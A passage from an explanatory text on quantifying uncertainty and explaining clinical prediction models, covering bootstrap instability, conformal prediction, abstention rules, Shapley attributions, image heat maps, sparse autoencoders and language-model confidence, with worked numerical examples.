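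Papers differ on whether missing information about a patient creates aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) counts a missing explanatory variable as aleatoric. *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI* (2026) treats missing scans as a source of epistemic uncertainty. Its model's internal measure of spread averaged 0.741 for patients without imaging and 0.521 for patients with complete data. According to *JUCAL* (2026), measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but collecting more data of the same kind can't.

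By the definitions above, the uncertainty is aleatoric while the lactate result is missing. Some of it is probably epistemic too if few patients in the training data lacked the test. Deciding how to respond matters more than classifying the uncertainty. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2026) raises the uncertainty score when an important input is absent, because a model's ordinary confidence score doesn't distinguish hard cases, which may need a specialist, from incomplete ones, which need the missing test.

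Information can also be missing when every field is filled in. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a lung cancer model that gave a wrong positive result for a 71-year-old man. The paper's method traced about half of the uncertainty to the entry "Smoker: Yes". An oncologist who looked at the case said doctors would need to know how much he smoked.

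### Objections to separating them

Many machine-learning papers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition contradicts the standard measure, which is the epistemic part in the formula above. The proof uses an unknown value that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training data come from one type of patient, whose outcomes are coin tosses regardless of the unknown value. The new patient is of a second type, whose outcome always equals the unknown value. Under the standard measure, all the uncertainty about the new patient's outcome is epistemic, yet more data from the first type would never reduce it, while observing the outcome of one patient of the second type would remove it.

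The example is extreme because the two types never mix in the training data. However, Young shows that even when the second type is only rare, a team needs a very large sample before the data help much. Similarly, if a hospital trains a model on adults, data from more adults may reveal very little about infants. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

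*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities. It proposes starting from the decision someone has to make and the loss from a wrong choice, then asking how far new data would reduce the expected loss. *Position* (2025), a paper about language-model agents, cites evidence that estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty overlap in practice. Aleatoric measures detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic measures, which are the ones meant to detect them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Deep Learning for Prediction of Radiation-Induced Xerostomia* (2026), a study of dry mouth after radiotherapy, both kinds of uncertainty rose as the predicted risk approached 50%.

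These objections are convincing enough that a team shouldn't present separate aleatoric and epistemic percentages as exact. It can still report what would reduce the uncertainty, such as a particular test, data from more patients of the same kind, or data from another hospital.

### Refitting the model on bootstrap samples

A team can see how much a prediction depends on the training sample by rebuilding the model on slightly different samples. To make a bootstrap sample, it draws patients at random from the training data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original. Some patients appear several times and others not at all. The team then repeats the entire model-building process on this sample, including any selection of predictors, and applies the new model to the original patients.

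Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, suggest at least 200 repetitions. Each repetition gives every patient an alternative prediction, and the middle 95% of a patient's alternatives form an interval. The average distance between the alternatives and the original prediction is the patient's mean absolute prediction error. A prediction instability plot shows all patients' alternatives against their original predictions, and a wider vertical spread means the predictions are less stable.

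They tried this on the GUSTO-I trial dataset, which has 40,830 heart attack patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. A logistic regression with eight predictors had an AUROC of 0.80. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, the alternatives ran from about 15% to 25%. The researchers then built the same kind of model on 500 randomly chosen patients, 35 of whom had died. The alternatives for a patient at 20% now ran from about 0% to 80%, even though the AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.82. Someone who looked only at discrimination would therefore have preferred this model. The AUROC also varied little between the refitted models, with 95% of its values between 0.77 and 0.82.

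*Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) distinguishes stability in the average prediction, the distribution of predictions, subgroups and individuals. Riley and Collins simulated 1,000 models, each trained on a different sample of 100 people. The average prediction usually stayed between 42% and 58%, but one person with a true risk of about 50% received predictions from 14% to 85%. Training on 385 people, the minimum under their sample-size formula, made the calibration curves fairly stable, but individual predictions still varied widely. Even with 5,000 people, the prediction for someone with a true risk of 50% could be about 10 percentage points off.

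How much a wide interval matters depends on the decision threshold. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* uses the example of statins, which doctors typically consider at a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10%. An interval from 30% to 95% may be acceptable because every value in it supports treatment, while a narrower interval from 5% to 30% may not be, because it includes the threshold. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* reports a child with a predicted risk of 20% and a bootstrap range of 10% to 30%. The threshold for high risk was 8%, so the child would be classed as high risk anywhere in that range.

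Uncertainty can also change the best single estimate. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted formula gives 5.1%, but the average over the bootstrap models is 4.7%, which favours no biopsy. The difference is too small to settle the decision, and his doctor could see from the wider distribution of estimates that it is close.

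### Equally accurate models that disagree

Bootstrapping keeps the team's other choices fixed, so it can make a prediction look more certain than it is. Barreñada and colleagues varied those choices for models that estimate whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They used all 594 combinations of 33 modelling approaches, 6 ways of defining and handling the data, and 3 hospitals that supplied the training patients. For each combination, they trained a separate model on each of 100 random samples, and they applied all 59,400 models to the same 100 real patients.

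| Source of variation | Patients per training sample | Average width of a patient's 95% range | Average share of models that disagree with the majority at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample only | 400 | 22 points | 6% |
| Training sample only | 10,000 | 4 points | 1% |
| All sources | 10,000 | 39 points | 11% |

With 10,000 training patients, sampling uncertainty nearly vanished, but the average patient's predictions still spanned 39 points, and one patient's spanned 99. The average AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93 throughout. The larger training samples were synthetic, and malignancy was common, at 37%, which widens the ranges. But every model used the same six predictors, so predictions from real teams' models may differ even more. Barreñada and colleagues don't conclude that hospitals should stop using such models. A model can improve decisions for patients as a group even if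 an equally useful model would have recommended something different for one of them.

Random steps in training can also change a prediction. A neural network starts from random values and is trained on the records in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) measures the effect with two numbers. One is the width of the middle 95% of a patient's predictions across retrained models. The other is the decision flip rate, the share of pairs of models that disagree about whether the patient is above the threshold. If 80 of 100 retrained models send an alert for a patient and 20 don't, 80 × 20 = 1,600 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is about 32%.

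Miller and Blume compared models ranging from logistic regressions with 6 parameters to neural networks with more than 34,000, and retrained each 100 times. In simulated data with 5,000 training patients, all the models had an average accuracy between 74.0% and 74.1%. The neural networks' predictions for individual patients were much less stable, both in the simulation and in GUSTO-I. Changing only the random seed altered these predictions about as much as replacing the whole training sample. Miller and Blume recommend choosing the more stable model when accuracy is similar. This is sensible, but a stable model can still be inaccurate. A model that gives everyone a 5% risk has a flip rate of zero, and a simple regression that omits an important interaction will make the same errors each time it is retrained.

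The comparison also depends on the models being equally good. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared a random forest with a logistic regression for predicting deaths in intensive care. The regression's AUROC was 0.049 below that of the best candidate, more than twice the 0.02 the study had allowed. Some of the disagreement between the two models may therefore exist only because one was worse.

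An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, and teams often report the spread between those predictions as epistemic uncertainty. The average is usually steadier than a single model's prediction, but the spread is harder to interpret. Young proves that it can shrink to zero while real uncertainty remains, and that in other conditions it mostly reflects how the team set the random starting values. Models trained on data from the same adults may all agree about an infant and all be wrong.

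Wang and colleagues estimate uncertainty by measuring how well a network can reconstruct a patient's inputs from its own compressed version of them. The reconstruction should be poor for patients unlike those in the training data. Their measure gives more weight to the inputs that influenced the prediction. They report that it beat ensembles on four medical datasets, but it did not always beat the plain entropy of the prediction. On the lung cancer data, the correlation with actual error was 0.69 for their method and 0.68 for entropy. On the colorectal cancer data, it was 0.60 for their method and 0.70 for entropy. A team should therefore test an elaborate uncertainty measure against entropy before adopting it.

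### Measuring the same patient again

Predictions can also vary because the input measurements vary. The FDA's draft guidance describes precision studies, in which staff measure the same patient several times. Repeatability is how closely the outputs agree when the operator and device stay the same, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when the operator and device differ. Suppose a nurse photographs one mole five times and a skin cancer model gives scores of 0.42, 0.47, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.46. The mean is 0.48 and the standard deviation is 0.05, or 10% of the mean. If a score of 0.50 or higher leads to a referral, two of the photographs would lead to one and three would not.

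Such a study is fairly inexpensive because nobody needs to establish whether the mole is cancerous, but it doesn't suit every device. Repeated X-rays would expose patients to extra radiation. A monitoring system can't measure the same state twice if the patient's condition keeps changing, which limits the usefulness of this kind of study for the deterioration model.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, chosen so that the set contains the true one at a target rate. This rate is called coverage. In the common "split" version, the team sets aside a calibration sample that the model did not train on. With 99 patients and a target of 90%, the steps are:

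1. Give each of the 99 patients a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the model gave it 70%, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model considered the truth unlikely.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th. The rank is (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90, and with other sample sizes the team rounds it up. Suppose the 90th score is 0.85.
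3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose score would be 0.85 or lower, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

The new patient's true diagnosis also has a score, though nobody knows it yet. If the new patient resembles the 99 calibration patients, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model produces longer sets.

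Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration patients and the new patient would not change the probability of any result. A different hospital, a new treatment or an epidemic can break this assumption. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, a single-centre study of coronary artery disease with 297 patients, notes that its coverage guarantee may weaken when patients or settings differ.

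Coverage is also only an average, over both possible calibration samples and patients. For one particular calibration sample of 99, the true rate is typically within about 3 points of 90%. A rate of 90% overall could be 95% for four fifths of patients and 70% for the rest.

Average coverage can be misleading for a rare outcome, as the invented hospital shows. If the team applies the method to its 10,000 recalibrated predictions, the cut-off score is 0.125. The 9,500 patients in the lower three bands get the set "will not deteriorate". In the top band, where the risk is 32%, "will not deteriorate" scores 0.32 and "will deteriorate" scores 0.68, so both exceed the cut-off and the set is empty. Coverage is 91.6%, above the target, although no patient's set includes "will deteriorate".

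The team could calculate a separate cut-off for each outcome, so that the sets also cover at least 90% of the patients who deteriorate. But then the sets for all 9,500 patients in the lower bands would contain both outcomes, and staff would learn nothing from them. Patients in the top band would get only "will deteriorate", although two thirds of them do not. For this model, a calibrated percentage is more useful than a set.

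### From a list of diagnoses to a patient's risk

Another weakness of a set of diagnoses is that some are far more dangerous than others. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical patient with chest discomfort. An AI system gives probabilities for five causes, and a separate table lists the 30-day risk of death or cardiac arrest for each.

| Cause | Probability for this patient | 30-day risk with this cause | Contribution to the patient's risk |
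|---|---|---|---|
| Gastro-oesophageal disease (such as reflux) | 0.52 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Muscle or bone pain | 0.18 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Acute coronary syndrome (such as a heart attack) | 0.18 | 15% | 2.70% |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 0.08 | 10% | 0.80% |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 0.04 | 50% | 2.00% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 5.57% |

The most likely cause is harmless, and a system that reported only that label would imply a risk of 0.1%. Multiplying each cause's probability by its risk and adding the results gives 5.6%, more than fifty times as much. Humpherys and Jones call this weighted average the propagated risk. Reporting only the top label ignores the other causes, which together have a 48% probability. It also understates the risk for patients given that label, because some patients labeled as having reflux have an undetected dissection, so the group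 will die more often than patients who really have reflux. A system that has only labels can correct this second error by measuring how often patients with each predicted label die.

The propagated risk equals the patient's true risk if two assumptions hold. One is that the model's probabilities for the causes are correct, which can fail when the system moves to a clinic with different patients. In another of the paper's examples, a breast imaging model assigns an image a 70% probability of being in a "probably benign" category and 30% of being in a more suspicious one, giving a 2.5% risk of cancer. Developers built the model in a setting where 10% of images were in the suspicious category. In a clinic where 40% are, the correct probabilities for the same image would be 28% and 72%, and the risk of cancer would be 4.6%.

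The other assumption, called rigidity, is that once the cause is known, nothing else about the patient changes the risk. This fails if the patient with chest discomfort also has very low blood pressure, because the risk from a heart attack is then higher than the table's 15%. It also fails if the patient's other results show that even a serious cause would be mild. The true risk could then be closer to 0.1% than to 5.6%, and the calculation would be worse than the label. All the figures are invented and the paper tests no real system, so it shows that the arithmetic works but not that clinicians would make better decisions with it.

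Suppose the team applies the conformal rule above, which keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. The set contains reflux, muscle pain and acute coronary syndrome. It leaves out pulmonary embolism and aortic dissection, which together have a probability of 12% but account for half of the patient's risk. The method has worked as designed, because coverage counts missing an aortic dissection and missing muscle pain as equal errors.

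Rescaling the three remaining probabilities to sum to 1 would make matters worse, because the patient's risk would then appear to be 3.1%. Humpherys and Jones recommend reporting the omitted probability instead. A doctor who knows that 12% is missing from the list, and that the missing causes carry risks between 10% and 50%, can work out that the patient's risk is between 4.0% and 8.8%.

### When the system gives no output

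An abstention rule tells the system to give no output when its uncertainty is too high and to leave the case to a person. To test a rule, a team sorts the held-out patients by uncertainty and calculates the error rate among the most certain 50%, 60% and so on up to 100%. Plotting these rates gives an error-against-coverage curve, where "coverage" means the share of patients who get an output. The term has a different meaning in conformal prediction.

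Suppose a diagnostic model makes 100 errors in 1,000 patients. If it answers only the 800 it is most certain about, it makes 48 errors, and the error rate falls from 10% to 6%. The error rate would fall this way only if the uncertainty score tends to be higher for patients the model gets wrong. Bakumenko and colleagues suggest that teams plot the error rate against the share of patients answered before clinical evaluation, then choose the operating point with clinicians. The other 200 patients still need a diagnosis, so the choice depends on who is available to see them.

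In one of the two patient groups in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Deep Learning for Prediction of Radiation-Induced Xerostomia*, leaving out the most uncertain 20% or so of patients raised net benefit across much of the range of thresholds. But when the outcome is rare, a rule like this can exclude the patients at highest risk. Entropy is highest when the predicted risk is near 50%, and the invented hospital's top band, at 32%, is the closest to that. If the system abstained on the most uncertain 5% of admissions, it would drop exactly the 500 patients who trigger alerts. The share of wrong decisions would fall from 6.8% to 3.6%, but the system would send no alerts. A better rule would abstain when a patient's interval includes the 15% threshold, or when the model has too little relevant data. Barreñada and colleagues mention requiring information equivalent to at least 10 patients behind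 each prediction.

Abstention can also inflate a system's reported accuracy. The FDA's draft guidance describes two hypothetical devices, A and B, that use phone photographs to detect a skin disease. They have the same diagnostic model, but A has a stricter quality check and rejects more photographs. Some of the rejected photographs are clear but hard to diagnose, so A appears more accurate.

For example, suppose the model is right about 95% of 900 easy photographs and 60% of 100 hard ones. Device B accepts them all and is right 91.5% of the time, while Device A rejects the hard ones and scores 95%. The guidance recommends reporting how many cases the check rejects and recalculating performance as if the model had got them all wrong. This worst case puts A at 85.5%, below the shared model's true 91.5%, but it stops a company from improving its reported results by rejecting difficult patients.

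### Confidence stated by a language model

A language model that answers medical questions can also give a confidence percentage with each answer, such as 90%. The model generates this percentage as text, and nothing ensures that it matches how often the model is right. A team can check the calibration of these percentages on questions with known answers. The team should also compare the percentages for right and wrong answers, because if nearly every answer comes with 90%, users can't use the percentages to decide which answers to check.

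Another test is to ask the same question several times in different words. If a model gives reflux in six replies and aortic dissection in four, a stated confidence of 95% in either is not believable. Consistent replies are weaker evidence that the confidence is justified, since a model can repeat the same mistake. Asking only for the most likely diagnosis leaves out the alternatives, so for the patient with chest discomfort, the team would need to ask for all the serious causes and test the probability the model gives each one.

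### What an uncertainty record should contain

Researchers disagree about whether to show uncertainty to users. Riley and colleagues argue that developers should always measure it, but they don't want doctors to present it to every patient by default, because some find it confusing or distressing. How clinicians react to it is a matter for user testing. In either case the team needs a record that others can examine. For the patient with no lactate result, it might look like this:

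| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the prediction | Risk of deterioration during this stay under usual care, for patients of this hospital |
| Estimate and interval | 20%, with 95% of bootstrap models between 12% and 31% |
| Agreement about the decision | 84% of bootstrap models are above the 15% threshold |
| Sources the interval leaves out | Choice of model type, definition of deterioration, differences between hospitals |
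| Missing information | Lactate; a result would change the risk to about 10% or 50% |
| Alternatives left out | None; a list of diagnoses would give the total probability of those omitted |
| Abstention | The rule, the share of patients with no output, what happened to them, and the worst-case error rate |
| Conformal sets, if used | Target coverage, size and dates of the calibration sample, and coverage for each outcome |
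| Versions | Model, recalibration, threshold and software |

Developers also have to share what others need to calculate the interval. Most published models come only as a formula or a web page that returns one number. Riley and colleagues want developers to supply the bootstrap models, the statistical uncertainty of the model's coefficients, or the original data with code. Without these, another hospital can only use its own patients to draw a calibration curve with a confidence band. The band shows the uncertainty for everyone with the same predicted risk, but not for a particular patient.

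## Explanations a team can build and how they are computed

Staff who know how much they can rely on a prediction may still want to know how the software produced it. A case-level explanation describes this for one patient, while a system-level explanation describes the software as a whole.

A team can build a model simple enough for people to read directly, or train a complex model and add explanations afterwards. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* calls the first approach intrinsic and the second post-hoc.

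### Models that people can read directly

A scorecard gives points for each finding and adds them up. In *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score*, Kotter, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2025) built one for ordinary wards from vital signs, age and sex. They trained a logistic regression and converted its coefficients into whole points between −5 and 5. The conversion barely reduced performance. With sensitivity set at 90%, 5.1% of positive predictions were right for both versions. But sepsis followed soon after 5% of the hours in the test data, so flagging every hour would have been right 5% of the time. The result is weak evidence for scorecards because the logistic regression was itself barely better than guessing.

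Small decision trees and rule lists use if-then statements, such as "if lactate is above 4 and heart rate is above 110, alert". Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes software that searches for the rule list with the lowest value of:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the software adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least 1 percentage point.

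An additive model learns a curve for each input and adds up their heights:

logit(risk) = constant + f₁(lactate) + f₂(heart rate) + …

The curves can bend, so risk might stay flat up to a lactate of 2 and climb steeply above 4. The best-known version is Microsoft Research's explainable boosting machine, which can also include terms for pairs of inputs. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), its explanations of individual predictions are exact because the contributions it displays are the same numbers it adds up to make them. A model with 40 curves and dozens of pair terms still takes a long time to read.

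### A Shapley attribution with two inputs

If the invented hospital's model is too complex to read, its team can calculate a feature attribution, which scores how much each input raised or lowered a particular prediction. The most common kind uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* calls SHAP, which applies this method to models, the dominant explanation method in anesthesiology.

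Suppose the model has only two inputs, lactate and heart rate. For one patient, the predicted risk is 5% with neither known, 15% with lactate alone, 8% with heart rate alone and 25% with both. The credit for each input depends on which one is added first, so the method averages over both orders.

| Order | Lactate adds | Heart rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then heart rate | 10 points | 10 points |
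| Heart rate, then lactate | 17 points | 3 points |
| Average | 13.5 points | 6.5 points |

The two attributions add up to 20 points, the full difference between 5% and 25%. Lactate alone adds 10 points and heart rate alone adds 3, so the other 7 come from an interaction that appears only when the model has both values. The method splits those 7 points equally between the two features, and a bar chart of the attributions would not show that they came from the interaction.

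For any number of inputs d, the attribution for input i is:

φᵢ = sum over sets S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the prediction when the model is given only the inputs in S, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. With two inputs, each weight is one half. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets, so most software estimates the sum from a sample of them or uses shortcuts specific to one type of model.

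### Baselines and correlated inputs

A model usually needs a value for every input, so the software typically fills in unknown values with those from other patients, and the team chooses which patients to use. The 5% starting point above is the average for all admissions. If the team instead used patients whose doctors had ordered a lactate test, who are sicker on average, the four predictions might be 18% with neither value known, 20% with lactate alone, 22% with heart rate alone, and 25% with both. Lactate would then get 2.5 points and heart rate 4.5, reversing their order even though the patient, the model and the 25% prediction are the same.

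A fixed baseline can be even more arbitrary. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) give an example in which every missing input is replaced with zero. Being male then gets an attribution of 0 if the database codes men as 0, and −10 if it codes them as 1, though the two models are equivalent. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on such assumptions and that a team should report them with the result.

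When inputs are correlated, the team must also choose how the software fills in missing values. Suppose a version of the model uses only lactate, and the same patient's risk rises from 5% to 15%. If the software fills in missing lactate values from patients at random, heart rate gets 0 points and lactate gets all 10. But people with a fast heart rate often have high lactate too. If the software draws only on patients with a similar heart rate, knowing the heart rate alone might raise the prediction to 8%. Heart rate then gets 1.5 points and lactate 8.5, although the model never uses heart rate.

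This also happens with real data. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that did not use body mass index. The second method still gave body mass index high importance because the index correlates with inputs the model did use, such as arm circumference. The first method avoids this but can test the model on impossible patients, such as someone with a very low weight and a very high body mass index.

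According to *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), this choice can change the character of the attributions as well as their size. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right method depends on the purpose. A developer looking for a bug needs to know what the model uses, which favours random filling. A researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about an illness may prefer the other method.

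Correlated inputs can make a ranking misleading even when the model uses both of them. In the anaesthesia review's example, SHAP can divide credit arbitrarily between creatinine and estimated glomerular filtration rate, two measures of kidney function. If each gets 4 points, both rank below an input with 5, although kidney function contributed 8 in total. Adding up the attributions for related inputs avoids this.

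### An attribution is not a cause of illness

Heart rate added 6.5 points to the patient's predicted risk, and a drug that slowed her heart would lower the prediction. But if her heart is beating fast to compensate for blood loss, the drug could harm her. The attribution describes how the prediction changes when an input changes, and doesn't show how treatment would affect the patient.

Attributions describe how a model reached its prediction and should not be read as causes of disease. *Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression* studied chronic lung disease in postmenopausal women. For one woman, the attributions raised the predicted chance of having the disease from a baseline of 9.3% to 55.1%. Across the group, smoking, arthritis and poor self-rated health generally raised the prediction, and having a job lowered it. It is more likely that illness keeps some people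 from working than that work protects their lungs. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* gives the same warning about its model of live births after fertility treatment.

### Heat maps for images

Single pixels mean little to a radiologist, so explanations of image models usually colour the regions that influenced the output. Grad-CAM, a common method, uses one of the network's last layers, which contains a stack of coarse grids that respond to different visual patterns. For a chosen diagnosis, the software:

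1. calculates how much the score for that diagnosis would change if the values in each grid rose slightly;
2. averages those changes to give each grid a weight;
3. adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values;
4. stretches the result over the original image.

*PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier with nine categories, comes with such maps. Clinicians reviewed 100 of them and found that 93 focused at least partly on the lungs or chest, while 9 showed visible attention to artifacts. The first figure is unsurprising because the chest fills most of a chest X-ray. The review also included only correctly classified images, so it cannot show whether the maps would help a doctor notice an error.

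The coarse grids make small findings hard to locate. *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* notes this problem and newer variants designed to reduce it. Heat maps also don't show how the model interpreted the region it used. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two almost identical maps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Similarly, a doctor can't tell from a bright patch over the lower right lung whether the model found signs of pneumonia or of a collapsed lung there.

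### Time windows and data sources

On a ward, a trend can matter more than the latest reading. Bakumenko and colleagues give the example of a patient whose score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, falls steadily for six hours before a high-risk prediction. To show this, a team can treat each block of time as one input and calculate its Shapley value. The explanation might then show that the last six hours added 9 points to the prediction and the previous day added 2.

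Such an explanation doesn't show how much the staff measured in each window. In the sepsis data that Kotter and colleagues used, about 32% of hours contained any measurement relevant to the models. They filled gaps with the last known value where possible, so an attribution to "the last three hours" could be based on a reading from that morning.

The same arithmetic works for whole data sources. Suppose a model combines vital signs with nurses' notes, and a patient's risk is 5% with neither, 12% with vital signs alone, 14% with notes alone and 17% with both. Of the 12-point increase, vital signs get 5 points (42%) and notes get 7 (58%). A doctor who sees that the notes contributed more can then ask which phrases mattered. But notes often repeat the vital signs, as in "breathing fast, doctor called", and the percentages don't show this overlap, which in this example is the 4 points that either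 source could provide alone.

### Concepts inside medical models

Some explanations use concepts clinicians already use, such as fluid around the lungs. Suppose a model reports a collapsed lung, and the strongest concept in the explanation is "chest tube". A radiologist might suspect that the model recognised the treatment instead of the disease.

Researchers have recently looked for these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) applied one to MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports, and extracted 16,384 features. A language model proposed a label for almost every feature, then used the label to predict when the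 feature would be active in new examples. Only 288 labels, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75 on this test, and 46% scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. The high-scoring labels covered findings such as a twisted or calcified aorta and the placement of chest tubes.

A feature can be present without affecting the output, so the researchers also strengthened or weakened selected features and compared the reports. Some reports changed as intended, but in others unrelated content changed or nothing changed.

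*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) studied two image models with 909,873 CT and MRI images. On anatomical tasks, ten sparse autoencoder features kept 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUROC, which fell from 0.91 to about 0.80. The percentage makes the result look better than it is, because guessing would keep 55%. An AI judge picked the right label from five for 70 of BiomedParse's 100 most interpretable features, and for 83 of 100 in DINOv3, a general-purpose model. The images showed only normal anatomy and no clinician checked the labels, so it is too early to use the labelled features to explain a diagnosis.

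### Counterfactuals and similar past cases

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. For the patient at 25%, it might be "With a lactate of 2.9 instead of 4.2, the risk would have been 14%, and the system would not have sent an alert." This is easy to understand and relates directly to the decision threshold. But a slower heart rate might also have brought the risk to 14%, so the software has to choose which version to show. Rudin points out that the most useful change is the one easiest for the person concerned, but the software usually lacks that information. Some changes are impossible, such as being ten years younger. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *CardioMeta*, add that counterfactuals drawn from observational data should not be read as causal, so the example is no reason to think that lowering her lactate would prevent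 deterioration.

Another option is to show similar past patients and what happened to them. The software compares the new patient's inputs, or the model's internal summary of them, with stored cases and returns the closest. Doctors often reason this way, although the clinicians whom Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed lacked time for it in emergencies. The list doesn't show why these cases were matched. It also has too few cases to estimate risk, so if two of five similar patients deteriorated, the new patient's risk is not necessarily 40%.

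Wesp and colleagues found similar scans by comparing only the five strongest features of each image. These scans were almost as similar to the original (0.954) as those found with the model's full internal summary (0.976). Both scores use the model's own measure of similarity, so the test does not show that a radiologist would find the scans similar.

The prototype networks that Rudin describes classify a new image by comparing its parts with parts of training images and adding up the similarities. The examples they display are therefore part of the calculation. In her example, the network identifies a sparrow by its head, throat and feathers. A user can see which parts the network matched but still has to guess what made them similar.

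### Citations and written rationales from language models

A language model can attach sources to its answers. If it writes that a patient stopped taking a blood thinner because of bleeding, it can link to the note that records this, and a doctor can check in seconds whether the note exists and supports the statement. Similarly, MAIRA-2 can draw a box on an X-ray around the area where it reports a finding. A citation doesn't show relevant evidence that the model left out, such as a later note restarting the drug. It also doesn't prove that the answer came from the cited passage, because the model could have produced the answer first and found support afterwards.

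A written rationale is a paragraph in which the model gives reasons for its answer. For example, it might say that fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray suggest pneumonia. Doctors can check each fact and judge whether the reasoning is medically sound. But a rationale, like a stated confidence percentage, is text that the model generates, and it can leave out what influenced the answer. *PSF-Med* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study why rewording a question can flip the answers of MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and text. If the wording changed the answer, a rationale that mentioned only the X-ray would be incomplete.

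### Accounts of the whole system

Global feature importance ranks inputs by how much they matter across all patients. A common version averages the size of each input's attributions, ignoring whether they raised or lowered the risk. Averaging can hide inputs that matter a great deal to a few patients. An input that adds 30 points to the risk of one patient in 100 and nothing for the rest averages 0.3 points, so it ranks below an input that changes every patient's risk by 1 point.

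The ranking is a good way to catch inputs that reveal the answer. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on a US survey of 442,067 adults to identify people who had had a heart attack. All ten reached an AUROC of about 0.89. When they removed two inputs, an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, every model's AUROC fell by about 0.05. People often get that diagnosis or scan because of known heart trouble. A clinician who saw these inputs at the top of a ranking could have questioned them before anyone reported the 0.89.

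If a system combines several models, its documentation should include the rule for combining them. Bakumenko and colleagues prefer a weighted sum with published weights, and cite an intensive care clinician who "would want to know the equation". Suppose a vital-signs model has a weight of 0.6 and a notes model has a weight of 0.4, both applied to logits. If they predict 20% and 40%, the combined risk is 27%, which readers can check with a calculator. The rule doesn't explain how either model reached its prediction. Many newer systems merge notes and images inside a neural network, so they have no such equation.

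The team also needs to record its data and software versions so that others can identify exactly which system produced a result. Hossain and colleagues kept the random seeds, feature lists, exclusion rules, patient counts, fitted data-preparation steps and saved models for a system that predicts diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease. The data-preparation steps matter because a mistake there can ruin a good model, as the Toronto kidney model showed. Even a readable model needs version records. Kotter and colleagues built a new scorecard from each random sample of their data, so their sepsis score has no single set of points for a nurse to learn. Model cards summarise such records for users.

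### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of black boxes with explanations added. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret.

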